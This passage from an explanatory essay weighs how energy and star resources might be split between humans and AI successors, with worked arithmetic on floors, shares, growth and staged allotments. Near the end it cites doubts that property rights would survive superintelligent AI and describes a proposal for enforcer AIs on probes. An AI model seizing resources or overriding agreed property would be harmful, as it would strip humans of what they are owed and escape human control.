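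| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | about 0.01% | about 2,200 watts |
| The Sun's whole output | 5 × 10^-12 % | nearly 5 trillion watts |

A human body needs about 100 watts from food to stay alive, so C would starve everyone at the first stage. At the second stage, it would leave people slightly worse off than they are today. A sensible agreement would therefore have to guarantee humans an amount at first and add the share only when the share became worth more. Similarly, a sufficiency floor matters only while a prioritarian formula gives humans less than the floor.

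Most of the resources that will ever exist are in the future, so a maximiser who values future well-being as much as present well-being should care mainly about how much the floor delays growth, even though successors could now get far more well-being from the 1% that keeps humans at present levels. Suppose total energy use doubles every year and the 1% would otherwise have gone into growth. Supporting humans would then slow the first year's growth by about 1%, a delay of less than four days. As the economy doubles, the same amount becomes half as large a share each year, so the whole delay comes to about a week. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, and successors would lose far less from a week's delay than from giving up 0.01% of its output for all that time. A generous floor during the scarce period could therefore take much less from successors than a tiny permanent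 share.

That calculation does not help successors who exist during the scarce period and do not have enough energy. They need it then, and under the positive thesis their claims compete with those of humans.

A right to future wealth doesn't feed anyone in the meantime either. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, another LessWrong post, discusses giving each person a fraction of the solar system's resources. People could do little with their fractions until somebody built collectors and habitats, so the post suggests letting them choose which of these projects their fractions would support. Humans who depended on such a plan would still need food until the projects were finished, and they would need to make sure that nobody else took the resources first. *How to Make the Future Better* cites the possibility that someone could grab unowned resources within the solar system as one reason space governance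 could be important.

### Claims that outgrow any allotment

A large enough supply of resources can meet any claim to a fixed amount, but not a claim that grows without end. If human energy use rose by 1% a year, it would reach 0.01% of the Sun's output in about 2,150 years and all of it in about 3,100. A share 10,000 times as large would therefore delay the shortage by only about 925 years.

Using more stars would sustain this growth only for a while. At 1% a year, human energy use would equal the output of all 2 × 10^21 reachable stars after about 8,000 years. By then nobody could have travelled more than 8,000 light years from home, and the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so the growth would have to stop long before humans had reached most of their own galaxy.

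The people in this example needn't be greedy. If the human population grew by 1% a year and each person used only what people use today, the dates would be the same, and humanity would fill its allotment in about 2,150 years. If the number of claimants stayed fixed, a satiable claim to room to improve, such as a claim to 50% more than enough, would take only a tiny part of that allotment.

Successors could reach the limit much sooner. If their energy use doubled every year from humanity's present level, it would equal the Sun's output after 44 years. The time when everybody had plenty could be short, and successors who had run out would then view the human 0.01% as a strict maximiser does.

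One response is to hold some resources back for later. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to a scenario where wealth before advanced AI determines who owns galaxies forever. It proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light years first and each more distant shell later, through some civic process or competition. The post reports a similar idea from material accompanying *AI 2040*, which is to distribute 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

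Among humans, this would prevent one generation's luck from settling everything. It could work badly for humans if their successors multiply. Suppose there is one successor per human at the first distribution, 1,000 at the second and a million at the third, and every individual gets an equal part. Humans get 5% of all resources in the first round, about 0.01% in the second and about 0.00001% in the third, so nearly everything they will ever have comes from the first round. A commenter on the post foresaw a version of this problem, in which people copy themselves to win more. The post's writer replied that all the copies of one being could count as a single claimant. That would protect humans against successors who duplicate themselves, but not against those who create many new and different minds.

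The post also proposes making shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, pledge them as security or lease them away. It compares the alternative to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received shares in state companies, sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade. Similarly, a human who sold twelve stars to a much cleverer successor in exchange for a comfortable century might be making a bad trade. But a ban on sales would also stop humans from trading distant stars they have no use for, which could make their allotment worth much less to them than its size suggests.

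Any share of the stars promised to humans would also need protection. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post from January 2026, doubts that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI with the power to enforce a short universal code, including respect for property. The essay leaves open how people should decide who uses what, so the code could enforce a human share of 0.01% or no share at all. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that he has no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.
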